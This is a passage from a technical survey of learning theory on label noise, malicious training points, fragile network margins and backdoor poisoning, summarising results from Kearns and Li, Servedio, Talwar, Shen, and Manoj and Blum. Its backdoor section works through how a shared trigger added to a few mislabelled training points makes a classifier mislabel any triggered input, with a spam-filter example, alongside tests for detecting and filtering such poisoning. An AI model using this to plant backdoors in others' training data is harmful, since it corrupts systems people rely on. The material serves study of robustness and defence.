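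They tested this with 20 training points, a flip rate of 10% and σ = 1. For ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, the training loss went to zero, the test error reached the optimum of 10%, and the highest and lowest training scores never differed by more than 6. Benign overfitting occurred even though d = 100 is too small for the theorem, since n‖μ‖² is 500 and n² is 400. But a score difference of 6 allows one gradient weight to be about 400 times another, which could let the flipped 10% dominate the gradient, so the ratio bound alone does not explain the optimal test error.

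*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) extends the sharp transition to noise that depends on the data. Memorising such noise can help the network classify rare, atypical examples.

### Unequal lengths, stronger signals and fewer dimensions

The proofs above mostly assume inputs that are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. For linear maximum-margin classifiers, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that only the noise parts have to be nearly perpendicular. The inputs can differ in length, and the clusters can be so far apart that two inputs from the same cluster are almost parallel. The noise can also have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For noise of variance 1 in every direction, the error rate exceeds ρ by at most a constant times

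(1 − 2ρ)⁻² · (ρn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

The first term does not depend on ‖μ‖, so once ‖μ‖² is far above d/n, moving the clusters further apart barely improves the bound. With correct labels, the bound keeps falling like 1/‖μ‖². Hashimoto and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in a narrower setting, so this is a real effect of false labels.

In the idealised example, as ‖μ‖ grows, the flipped points lie deeper inside the wrong cluster, and the classifier can fit them only by relying heavily on their noise. In the limit, each of the ten flipped points has accumulated nine times as much gradient weight as a clean one, so together they hold half the total. The clean points still determine the direction, because they regain weight whenever w turns too far from μ. But the average distance of new clean points from the boundary levels off at about 42, while with correct labels it would grow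 without limit.

The new theorem does not reduce the number of dimensions required. For Gaussian noise of fixed variance, d must still be far larger than n². Benign overfitting then occurs if ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4) and provably fails if ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller, which is the same threshold for n‖μ‖⁴/d as before. If the noise is assumed only to have bounded fourth moments, the general theorem requires d to be at least of order n³.

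Frei and colleagues leave open whether networks can overfit benignly when they have enough weights to fit the data but fewer input dimensions than training points. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on neural networks still require far more dimensions than training points, and studies data of fixed dimension instead.

A recent theorem doesn't need the dimension condition, but it doesn't concern gradient descent. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network drawn uniformly at random from those of a given size that fit every training label. They assume a much smaller network can represent the true labeling. Their adversary is stronger than the one in the cluster models because it sees the inputs before choosing which labels to corrupt. If it corrupts a constant fraction ρ of the labels, the probability of a wrong output on new data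 is at most of order Wρ, up to logarithmic factors, where W is the width of the large network.

Madhow and Wang call this tempered overfitting, because the guaranteed error is proportional to the noise and does not vanish. This is an upper bound, so the true error may be lower. The bound holds for a suitably chosen number of training points and a depth that grows with that number. It gets worse again for much larger datasets. It also weakens quickly with width, and at W = 100 it gives no guarantee once the corruption rate reaches 1%, because Wρ is then 1.

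## Arbitrary corrupted points: how large a fraction can be tolerated

Under malicious noise, the adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels of the bad points and can align them all in the most harmful direction. For clean data with margin γ and inputs of norm at most 1, the first-step calculation put the critical fraction ρ of bad points for such an attack at γ/(1 + γ). The largest ρ at which a learner can still achieve an error rate of at most ε on new clean points depends on ε, γ and the distribution of the clean points.

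### A limit for every algorithm

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε once ρ exceeds

ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 1%, the limit is 0.99%. Unlimited data and computing time do not raise it.

A small example from Servedio (2003), *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, shows how the proof works. Suppose the true label is either the sign of the first coordinate or the sign of the second, and the learner does not know which. Both rules label (1, 1) as +1, but they give (1, −1) opposite labels.

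1. Let (1, −1) make up a share p = ρ/(1 − ρ) of the clean data, and let (1, 1) make up the rest.
2. The learner receives a clean point with probability 1 − ρ, so it sees (1, −1) with its true label with probability (1 − ρ)p = ρ.
3. The adversary gets a turn with probability ρ and always supplies (1, −1) with the false label.

The learner therefore sees (1, −1) equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. More data cannot help, because both rules lead to the same distribution of training points. Any answer for (1, −1) is wrong under one of the rules, and the error rate under that rule is p, which exceeds ε exactly when ρ exceeds ε/(1 + ε). Kearns and Li call this technique the method of induced distributions.

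A wide margin does not remove the limit. Both points in the example are at distance 1 from each possible boundary, and their length is only √2. The example is hard because one kind of input is rare and the other inputs don't determine its label, so the adversary can match each of its clean copies with a corrupted one.

Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of data. A common strategy is to pick the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, this strategy can need on the order of dε/Δ² examples, where Δ is the gap between ρ and the limit. For d = 1,000, ε = 1% and ρ = 0.9%, that is about 12 million examples. Finding that classifier can also take an impractical amount of computation. The efficient algorithm that Kearns and Li proposed tolerates only a corrupted fraction of order ε/d.

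### What a margin buys

When the clean data has a margin, efficient algorithms can tolerate a corrupted fraction that does not depend on the dimension. Servedio proved this with boosting, which repeatedly trains a weak classifier on a reweighted training set and combines the results. The weak classifier here is the weighted sum of the vectors y x, which is a gradient step from w = 0 with unequal weights. By the same bound as for a gradient step, its component along the best separator u is at least γ/2 if the bad points' share q of the total weight is at most γ/4.

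The remaining task is to keep q small. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can put a great deal of weight on a few noisy points. Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, never gives a point a weight above 1, and it stops when the average weight falls below ε/4. Until then, the bad points' share of the weight is at most 4/ε times their share of the sample. Training thus ends before the clean points have lost so much weight that the bad ones can take over. Allowing for an unlucky sample with twice the expected number of bad points, the method works for

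ρ ≤ εγ/32.

For ε = 1% and γ = 0.01, the tolerated fraction is one bad point in 320,000. The output is a single linear classifier. All but a fraction ε/2 of the clean training points lie at least γ/(8 + γ) (about an eighth of the maximum margin) from its boundary. Training may take up to 128 million rounds in this example.

Each bad point can cause the perceptron to make on the order of 1/γ extra mistakes, and a standard conversion of this bound shows that it also tolerates a corrupted fraction of order εγ. Servedio also used the Kearns–Li limit to show that no boosting algorithm can guarantee a cap on the weights 64 times lower than SmoothBoost's.

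*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) raised the tolerated fraction to order εγ√log(1/γ) for γ below 1/7. The extra factor √log(1/γ) is only about 2 at γ = 0.01. The weak classifier is a majority vote of about log(1/γ) random linear classifiers. Most such votes are useless, but a fraction of at least order γ² are slightly better than the weighted sum, and the algorithm draws enough of them to find one. The final classifier takes a vote over these majority votes, so its boundary is no longer linear.

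### Why a convex loss alone cannot do better

Long and Servedio also proved that no method that only minimises a convex loss can tolerate a corrupted fraction larger than order εγ. In their example, the clean data consist of two points in the plane, both with label +1. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.01, the point A ≈ (0.01, 0) makes up 2% of the clean data and B = (0, 1) makes up 98%. The maximum margin is 0.01.

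The adversary controls a fraction ρ = 16εγ, or 0.16%, of the points. Half of these are at (1, 0) with label −1. The other half are copies of B with label −1, which ensure that the loss has a minimum.

At any w whose first coordinate is zero, A and (1, 0) both have score zero, so they have the same gradient weight. The clean copies of A pull the first coordinate up with a total strength proportional to 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The bad points at (1, 0) pull it down harder, with strength 0.0008, because they are 100 times as far from the origin. The copies of B do not affect this coordinate. Since the loss is convex, its minimum must have a negative first coordinate, which misclassifies A and gives an error rate of 2%.

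The proof works for any differentiable convex loss that never increases with the score and has a negative slope at zero, and it allows common penalties on the size of the weights. The same calculation works for the hinge loss. The 98% of clean data at B cannot keep A correctly classified because they do not push the weights in the direction that would classify A correctly.

### Dense pancakes

Both impossibility proofs use a rare, isolated point. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) introduced a condition that excludes such points. For a unit vector v, a clean point's pancake is the set of all labelled points whose signed distance y⟨v,x⟩ is within τ of that point's. If every input is multiplied by its label, the pancake is a flat slab perpendicular to v. A pancake is dense if it contains at least a share κ of the clean data. The dense pancake condition requires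 that for every direction v, all but a share β of the clean points have dense pancakes.

A proof by contradiction shows that, if τ is at most γ/2, the w that minimises the hinge loss over all vectors no longer than 1/γ cannot misclassify a clean point whose pancake is dense in the direction of w.

1. No point in the pancake is more than γ/2 on the correct side of the boundary. Since ‖w‖ is at most 1/γ, the scores there are at most ½, and the hinge loss gives every clean point in the pancake its full gradient weight of 1.
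2. Each of these points pulls w along u with a strength of at least γ. With n training points, their total pull is at least κ(1 − ρ)nγ. No other clean point pulls against u.
3. At the minimum, all the pulls must cancel. If the bad points are not strong enough to cancel the pull of the pancake, w cannot be the minimum.

If w has the greatest length allowed, the pulls need to cancel only in directions perpendicular to w. Talwar shows that the pancake then keeps at least 86% of its pull. The classifier can therefore misclassify a clean point only if the bad points outweigh all of that point's neighbours, which regain their full weight when the point does.

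Malicious points can all have length 1 and point in the same direction, so their total pull is ρn. The tolerated fraction is then about κγ, or about 2% for κ = ¼ and γ = 0.1. The error rate is at most β, which can be far smaller than ρ. This is consistent with the Kearns–Li limit, which applies only when nothing is assumed about the data. In Long and Servedio's example, the pancake of A in the direction (0, 1) contains only a share 2ε of the clean data, and Talwar's condition again gives a fraction of order εγ.

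An adversary who can only flip labels does much less damage. Suppose the data come from a few clusters whose distributions are log-concave (the logarithm of the density is concave, as with Gaussians) and have variance about 1/d in every direction. The inputs then point in many different directions and mostly cancel when added. Even if the adversary picks the worst ρn points, their total pull is only of order ρn/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, plus ρn times the length of the cluster centres.

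If γ is a large enough multiple of 1/√d and the centres' norms are not much larger than γ, the pull of the flipped points is of order ρnγ. The pancake's pull is also proportional to γ, so the margin cancels when the two are compared. Hinge-loss minimisation then tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels, though Talwar does not give its value.

Such clusters also have dense pancakes. Along any direction, most of a cluster lies within order log(1/β)/√d of its centre, so τ can be of that order. With k equally large clusters, κ is of order 1/k. The proof requires dense pancakes only in the direction of the trained classifier. Talwar notes that this condition is easier to check on clean validation data. The proof also covers solutions with a small enough gradient, such as those that stochastic gradient descent finds on a suitable smooth loss.

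Assumptions about the data distribution can raise the tolerable fraction of corrupted points even without a margin. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) proves tolerance to corrupted fractions of order ε²/log(d/ε) for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and ε³/log²(d/ε) for a log-concave distribution with equal variance in every direction. Awasthi, Balcan and Long later improved both to order ε.

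### Soft outlier removal

Shen combines a margin with log-concave clusters and shows that a constant fraction can be tolerated for malicious points too. The pull of ρn in Talwar's analysis arises when the bad points line up, but points that line up also increase the variance in their direction. Shen's algorithm uses this in three steps, where r bounds the length of the cluster centres and ρ₀ is an upper bound on ρ that the learner knows.

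1. Discard every point longer than r + log(9n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
2. Give each point a sample weight aᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to at least (1 − 2ρ₀)n, and for every unit vector v, the sum of aᵢ⟨v,xᵢ⟩² must be at most σ²n, where σ² = 2(1/d + r²).
3. Minimise the hinge loss over all w no longer than 1/γ, with each point's loss multiplied by its sample weight.

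The second step is called soft outlier removal. With high probability a solution exists, because giving every clean point weight 1 and every bad point weight 0 meets the conditions. The learner cannot identify that solution, but any other solution also works, and a linear program finds one in polynomial time.

For example, let d = 1,000 and let the cluster centres be very close to the origin. The clean points then have a variance of about 0.001 in every direction. If 1% of the points are bad, have length 1 and all point the same way, they add 0.01 to the variance in that direction. To keep the total within the limit σ² = 0.002, the bad points' average weight has to fall to about a tenth. Bad points that look like clean ones keep their weight, but their inputs do not all point the same way.

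In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total pull of the bad points in any direction to

σ√(2ρ₀) · n.

The pull of a dense pancake must exceed this. The clean points in it keep a total weight of at least (κ − 4ρ₀)n, and Shen proves that the classifier is right about the point if

(γ/4)(κ − 4ρ₀) > σ√(2ρ₀).

When r is at most 2γ, σ is below 3γ. The margin therefore cancels from this inequality too, leaving roughly κ > 16√ρ₀, so the tolerated fraction depends only on the density of the pancakes.

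### The theorem and its constants

Shen's theorem applies if the clean data meet these conditions for a target error ε below 2/3:

- They come from at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters with a variance of at most 1/d in every direction.
- They have a margin of γ ≥ 16 log(2/ε)/√d, and the cluster centres have length at most 2γ.

If ρ is at most 2⁻³² and the learner draws

n = 2¹⁷ · d · log⁴(8d/(εδ))

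points, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a linear classifier with an error rate of at most ε.

For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 1%, with natural logarithms, n is about 14 trillion. The limit of 2⁻³² is about one point in four billion, so a training set of this size would contain about 3,300 bad points. The margin would have to be at least 2.7, or 85 times the standard deviation of a cluster in any one direction. The typical distance of a point from its cluster's centre is at most about 1. The margin can be smaller than this distance only above roughly 7,200 dimensions.

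For ordinary error targets, Servedio's older guarantee is much stronger than Shen's. If no input is longer than ten times the margin, Servedio's bound allows one bad point in 32,000 for ε = 1%, and Shen's constant exceeds Servedio's bound only when ε is below about one in 13 million. Shen's theorem is a result about very small error rates, where every earlier bound for efficient algorithms depended on ε or γ.

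The tolerated fraction is so small largely because the proof's estimates are loose. Its last inequality allows 2⁻²⁸, and using the lemmas without rounding gives almost 2⁻²⁴, or one in 17 million. The fraction also shrinks as the number of clusters k grows, because it is proportional to κ² and the proof uses κ = 1/(4k). With two clusters instead of 64, the same calculation gives about 2⁻¹⁴, or one in 16,000.

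The constant cannot be raised to one half, a goal Shen calls important to investigate. The two-point example also works with tight clusters around γ(1, 1) and γ(1, −1), which satisfy Shen's assumptions. If the data form k equal clusters, an adversary who controls a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the data can add as many false copies of one cluster as it has real points. The tolerable fraction is therefore at most one third for two clusters and about 1.5% for 64.

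The theorem bounds only the error rate, but a small change to its proof also gives a margin. Suppose τ is at most γ/4 and the classifier's boundary is less than γ/4 from some clean point. Every point in that point's pancake then has a signed distance of at most γ/2, so the clean ones keep their full gradient weight and the same contradiction follows. Therefore, if γ is at least 32 log(2/ε)/√d, twice what Shen requires, all but a fraction ε of new clean points are correctly classified and at least γ/4 from the boundary.

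### Why the convex-loss limit does not apply

Shen's algorithm minimises a convex loss and tolerates a corrupted fraction of more than order εγ. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's theorem for two reasons. First, their theorem concerns a loss that counts every training point equally, whereas Shen reweights the points before minimising the loss. Second, their hard dataset includes a point that makes up only 2ε of the clean data. Shen assumes that each cluster holds at least 1/64 of the clean data, which excludes this dataset for any ε below 1/128.

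Talwar's result shows the effect of density without reweighting. With the ordinary hinge loss, dense pancakes alone replace εγ with γ in the tolerated fraction. Reweighting the points through soft outlier removal then eliminates the remaining factor of γ. Reweighting without density could not reach a constant fraction, because the Kearns–Li limit would still apply.

### Fewer samples, better constants and stronger adversaries

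Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, reduce the number of samples needed when the true classifier uses only s of the d coordinates. They add a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Their outlier removal checks a relaxed version of the variance in sparse directions, because finding the worst such direction exactly is NP-hard. The algorithm needs on the order of s² log⁵ d samples, times a factor that depends on ε and δ. At least order s(log(1/ε) + log(d/s)) samples are necessary even without noise.

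The theorem allows a fraction 2⁻²⁸ of the points to be corrupted. According to the paper, more careful constants would give 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, which is about one in two million for 64 clusters and one in 2,000 for two.

In the malicious model, the adversary may replace only a random subset of the points. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which points to replace. Talwar's bound of order γ applies to both models. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) proves that an algorithm can tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted points under nasty noise too. For k classes, its algorithm tolerates a fraction of 1/(2¹²k²), which is one point in 16,384 for two classes.

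The algorithm first groups the inputs into clusters with a method that resists outliers. It then discards every point whose label differs from the majority in its cluster and minimises the hinge loss on the rest. The clusters only need to have variance at most σ² in every direction, but without log-concavity the margin must be of order σ√(k/ε) instead of σ log(k/ε). For two classes and ε = 1%, the distance from the boundary must be at least 80σ, compared with 36σ for log-concave clusters.

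All these guarantees concern the average error rate, and an error rate of ε still allows a mistake on a particular input. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that an adversary may want such a mistake, and backdoors are a related threat. Balcan and colleagues therefore design learners that output, with each prediction, how large a corrupted fraction it can withstand. Roughly, such a guarantee is possible only for inputs on which all classifiers with low error agree.

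In the table, inputs have length at most 1 wherever the tolerated fraction depends on γ.

| Assumption on the clean data | Algorithm | Fraction of bad points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any, even with unlimited computing time | Impossible above ε/(1 + ε) (Kearns and Li) |
| Margin γ | SmoothBoost | εγ/32 (Servedio) |
| Margin γ < 1/7 | Smooth boosting with random votes | Order εγ√log(1/γ) (Long and Servedio) |
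| Margin γ ≤ 1/8 | Minimise any convex loss, all points counted equally | Fails at 16εγ for ε ≤ 1/8 (Long and Servedio) |
| Uniform on a sphere, no margin | Boosting with outlier removal | Order ε²/log(d/ε) (Klivans and colleagues) |
| Margin γ and dense pancakes | Minimise the hinge loss | Order γ (Talwar) |
| Margin of order 1/√d or more, a few log-concave clusters | Minimise the hinge loss | A constant, for flipped labels only (Talwar) |
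| Margin of at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d, up to 64 log-concave clusters | Soft outlier removal, then hinge loss | 2⁻³² (Shen) |
| Similar, with a true classifier that uses few coordinates | The same with sparsity constraints | 2⁻²⁸ (Zeng and Shen) |
| Two classes, clusters of bounded variance, margin of order σ/√ε | Clustering, majority labels, then hinge loss | 2⁻¹⁴, even under nasty noise (Adhikari and Zeng) |

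## What a margin guarantee for a network leaves open

The theorems on flipped labels control only a network's normalised margin, which is not a distance in input space, or its error rate on clean data. The margin and the error rate can both be good even if a small perturbation changes the prediction on almost every input. This can happen even when every training point is clean. An attacker who corrupts some training points can also choose in advance which change to an input will cause the error.

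### Two networks that fit the same points

The first problem appears in a small example adapted from *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). The example has 2,500 training points in 10,000 dimensions. Point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first 1,250 points have label +1 and the others −1. Every point has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart.

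Network A has one hidden ReLU neuron for each point. Neuron i divides coordinate i by 50, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output weight is the label of point i. On point i, neuron i outputs 1 and the others output 0, so every training point has a score of 1. A perturbation shorter than 50 cannot switch that neuron off or another one on, so network A's margin is 50.

Network B has only two neurons and computes

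φ(S₊/100) − φ(S₋/100),

where φ is the ReLU, S₊ is the sum of the first 1,250 coordinates and S₋ is the sum of the next 1,250. Again every training point has a score of 1. But lowering each of the first 1,250 coordinates by 0.04 and raising each of the next 1,250 by 0.04 takes any positive point to the boundary. The length of this perturbation is only 2. That is also the maximum margin γ of a linear classifier on these points, so network B gains nothing from being nonlinear.

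The normalised margin ranks the two networks in the opposite order. It is the smallest score divided by the squared length of all the weights, including the hidden biases, and it equals 0.44 for network B and 0.0002 for network A. Network A needs 2,500 neurons, each with a bias of −1 that adds to the squared length. For such networks, the distance to the boundary is at least twice the normalised margin. This guarantees a distance of 0.89 for network B, where the actual distance is 2, and 0.0004 for network A, where it is 50.

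### Training leads to the fragile kind

Once a two-layer ReLU network fits every training point, gradient descent with very small steps turns its weights towards a stationary point of the normalised margin. This follows from the work of Lyu and Li and later authors. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is fragile if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Their theorem assumes m inputs of length √d, with at least a fixed share in each class, and

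m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest inner product between two inputs, ignoring its sign. A perturbation of order √(d/m) then flips the prediction on every training point, although a network like A would withstand perturbations of order √d. In the example, p = 0 and the condition allows up to 3,333 points.

The perturbation z is a multiple of the sum of the vectors y x. For a positive point x, the proof compares the network's output at x with its output at x − z.

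1. All training points have the same score, which can be scaled to 1. A point with a higher score would have no gradient weight in the limit, and the other inputs overlap with it too little to produce that score.
2. Moving from x to x − z does not increase the input to any neuron with a positive output weight.
3. The first part of the move brings every neuron with a negative output weight at least to its threshold. The rest raises the combined output of these neurons by at least 2, so the network's output falls from 1 to −1 or lower.

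The same z works for every training point, up to its sign, and depends only on the training data. Every network that training could approach therefore misclassifies the perturbed points, whatever its width or starting weights. The theorem covers only cases with fewer points than dimensions, but the effect also appeared with more points in experiments. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the lowest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

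*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new data and to training sets much larger than d. The data are correctly labelled and form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. If the training set has at least k ln² d points, but not super-polynomially many, every stationary point has a low error rate on new clean data. But when each class holds a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the prediction on almost all new points. Another network, with one neuron per cluster, keeps its prediction on almost all new points under any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

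Low clean error and fragility have the same cause here. At a stationary point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the proof shows that the clusters' total contributions are all of the same order. This balance keeps the clean error low, but it also makes the output sensitive to movement in all k directions at once, as in network B. For perpendicular centres, √(d/k) is again the maximum margin of a linear classifier.

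The assumptions are strict, especially for noisy clusters. With ten perpendicular centres and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, the stated condition requires more than 50 million dimensions. But 3,400 dimensions are enough if the noise has a total length of about 1.

### Finer labels

These theorems concern the limit of training, which may take very long to reach. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study gradient descent after finitely many steps and find the same fragility. They assume exactly perpendicular cluster centres of length √d, noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, small starting weights and classes with similar numbers of clusters. After on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the step size, each hidden neuron points almost exactly along the average of one class's centres. Accuracy is then close to 100% on clean data but close to zero under perturbations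 of order √(d/k).

The proposed remedy is to label each training point with its cluster instead of its class. The network then has k outputs, and gradient descent raises output j on cluster j and lowers it on the other clusters. Each neuron ends up pointing along a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant.

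Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues construct another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). The gain in robustness therefore also depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

Their proof needs d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion dimensions for ten clusters if the constant is 1. The averaging also appeared in their simulation with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions. For tests on real images, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and the ten classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-class task better than networks trained on the two merged labels.

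### Adversarial training changes the features

For linear classifiers, adversarial training with perturbations shorter than γ leads to the same direction as clean training. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves that in networks the two can lead to different solutions, using data that resemble images. Each input consists of many patches. A few contain a strong feature of the correct class, like a cat's ears, and most contain a weak one, like the texture of fur. All features are perpendicular, and an attacker may change each coordinate enough to erase the weak features but not the strong ones.

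In the simulation, each input has one patch with a feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches with a feature of strength 1. The activation is cubic near zero, so early in training the growth of each feature's weight depends on the sum of the cubed strengths, which is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak ones. The weak features grow faster and soon fit the labels. The gradient weights then fall towards zero, and the strong feature stops growing before the network has learned it.

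Adversarial training starts the same way, because the attack is a single gradient step and has little effect while the weights are small. Once the network relies on the weak features, the attack can cancel them. It can change each coordinate by at most 1.2, so it can only reduce the strong feature from 2 to 0.8. Attacked points therefore keep their gradient weight until the network has learned the strong feature. In the simulation, this happened after about 150 passes through the data. Before that, clean accuracy was perfect and accuracy under attack was zero.

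Li and Li prove that, under attack, a two-layer convolutional network has almost no accuracy after standard training and almost perfect accuracy after adversarial training. The theorem covers adversarial training that attacks every training point, so it leaves open whether attacking a fraction would be enough. In experiments on three image datasets, adversarial training also strengthened robust features and suppressed the others. But the experiments took the robust features from an adversarially trained network, so the measurement is partly circular.

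### A shared direction in the corrupted points

In a backdoor attack, an adversary adds the same small change, called a trigger, to a minority of the training points and gives them a false label. The adversary wants a classifier that works normally on clean inputs but gives the false label to any input with the trigger. For example, a spam filter might let through every message that contains a certain invisible character.

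The earlier example of benign overfitting shows how this can work. It had 100 training points in 100,000 dimensions, ten of them with flipped labels, and cluster centres μ and −μ of length 10. Suppose now that all ten flipped points come from the negative cluster and that the adversary has added the same vector η to each. Let η have length 40, about an eighth of the length of an input, and let it be perpendicular to μ and to the training noise. The first step from w = 0 then gives

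w = 80μ + 10η + (the sum of each point's noise times its given label).

Clean training points still score 108,000. The trigger adds 16,000 to the flipped points' scores, raising them from 92,000 to 108,000. All 100 points therefore score 108,000, so w is already the maximum-margin separator for the given labels, and further training does not change its direction.

New clean points lie 2.43 from the boundary on average, compared with 2.45 when the training data lacks the trigger, and w still classifies 99.3% of them correctly. For a new negative point with the trigger, the signal contributes −8,000 and the trigger +16,000, so w labels it +1 with the same 99.3% probability. All ten altered points share the trigger η, whereas each ordinary flipped point has its own noise, and the adversary can add η to any input.

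With fewer altered points, the trigger must be longer. With only one, its length would have to exceed about 99 to fool the classifier on most negative inputs.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove when backdoor attacks are possible for any learner that fits the whole training set. In their linear case, the clean data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space, and the trigger is perpendicular to it. The adversary needs on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε altered points for the attack to fail on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. This number of altered points does not depend on the number of clean points, so the corrupted fraction can be arbitrarily small.

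The adversary may not need to know the data. In enough dimensions, a random unit vector is almost perpendicular to the subspace and works as a trigger. With clean margin γ, the result in the 2021 paper requires d to be of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². Manoj (2025), in the thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, reduces this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 50, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the two requirements are about 43,000 and 5,500 dimensions, ignoring constants.

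For other classifiers, Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label arbitrarily while still labeling clean data correctly. In their framework, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the class can memorize at least one set of altered inputs in this way. In the linear case, the capacity is at least d − s. But it is zero for linear classifiers through the origin if the clean data fill a convex region and the altered inputs must stay inside it, because any change to the labels there would cause errors on clean data.

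### When a failure to fit reveals the trigger

Contamination by a short trigger is detectable when the clean data have a wide margin. Manoj and Blum consider linearly separable data with maximum margin γ and inputs of length at most R. The trigger may move an input by at most γ. If the training set has enough clean points and enough altered ones, no weight vector w of length at most 1/γ gives every point a score of at least 1. The maximum-margin separator would achieve these scores on clean data alone, so the absence of such a w shows that the training set is contaminated.

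The proof assumes that some w passes this test and derives a contradiction.

1. With enough samples of both kinds, w also gives most new clean points, and most new points with the trigger, scores of at least 1 for the labels used in training.
2. At least one negative input x must therefore satisfy both conditions: ⟨w,x⟩ is at most −1, and after the trigger is in place the product is at least 1.
3. The trigger has raised the product by at least 2. Since w is no longer than 1/γ, the trigger must be at least 2γ long, which contradicts the limit of γ.

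The argument rules out every trigger shorter than 2γ. It also shows that a trigger of length b limits the margin to b/2 for any linear classifier that gets an input right but misclassifies its altered copy. For constant error rates, the test needs on the order of (R/γ)² + log(1/δ) points of each kind. Only the number of altered points matters, so a tiny fraction of a large dataset can be enough.

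The learner must know γ to use the test. One ordinary labelling error can also make the test fail, so a failure does not prove that there is a backdoor. The test would not help in the 100-point example, because the clean clusters overlap slightly and have no true margin, and the training margin is nearly the same with the trigger (32.9) as with all labels correct and no trigger (33.2).

Adversarial training extends the idea to other classifiers. Suppose the learner knows which triggers are possible and can minimise the error under the worst of them. If that error stays high on the training set, the learner rejects the data. If it is low and there are enough clean points, the classifier resists all these triggers on new data, because training has already tested it against them on the clean points. In a trial on MNIST, Manoj and Blum found that the training loss under attack rose with the fraction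 of poisoned images, and that classifiers with a low training loss under attack also had a low test loss under attack.

Rejecting a dataset does not identify its corrupted points. Manoj and Blum prove that removing enough of them takes essentially as much data as learning a classifier that resists the triggers. If an algorithm can filter a training set with up to a third of its points corrupted, adversarial training on the remaining points gives a resistant classifier. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a corrupted fraction of 2ρ can be turned into a filter for a corrupted fraction of ρ, for ρ up to one sixth. The two tasks also take similar computing time if the learner can minimise the worst-case error efficiently. This is possible for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers, but may be intractable for other classifiers.

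## Experiments that perturb only part of the training set

When training attacks only some of the points, the theorems for linear classifiers guarantee the other points a smaller margin, or only a correct label. Losch and colleagues measured what happens to unattacked images when the classifier is a neural network. They fixed the attacked part A and the clean part B before training and minimised a version of the mixed objective, so the network was never trained on an attacked version of any image in B.

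Many of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. During training, the attack took seven gradient steps and could move an image by at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several stronger attacks, and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

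An attack on a network can miss errors that a better attack would find, so robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation the attack is allowed to make. It does not certify a margin for any single image.

### Classes that training never attacked

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero. Attacking only one class during training raised robust accuracy on the other nine to between 17.1% (when the attacked class was cars) and 37.8% (when it was cats). Full adversarial training gave the nine classes other than cats an average robust accuracy of about 72%, so attacking cats alone, a tenth of the data, achieved roughly half of that.

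A likely explanation for this result is that classes share features. In Li and Li's theorem, adversarial training makes a network learn strong features instead of relying on weak ones. A network that stops using fragile textures to recognise cats may also stop using them to recognise trucks. The covering argument for random copies cannot explain the result, because in that argument a copied point protects only close neighbours with the same label.

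The protection varies widely between classes. Attacking only the cat images during training gave a robust accuracy of 61% on cars but 16% on deer, compared with 85% and 60% under full adversarial training. Attacking a similar class did not always give the most protection. Attacking only cars gave a robust accuracy of 35% on trucks, while attacking only birds gave 56% on trucks.

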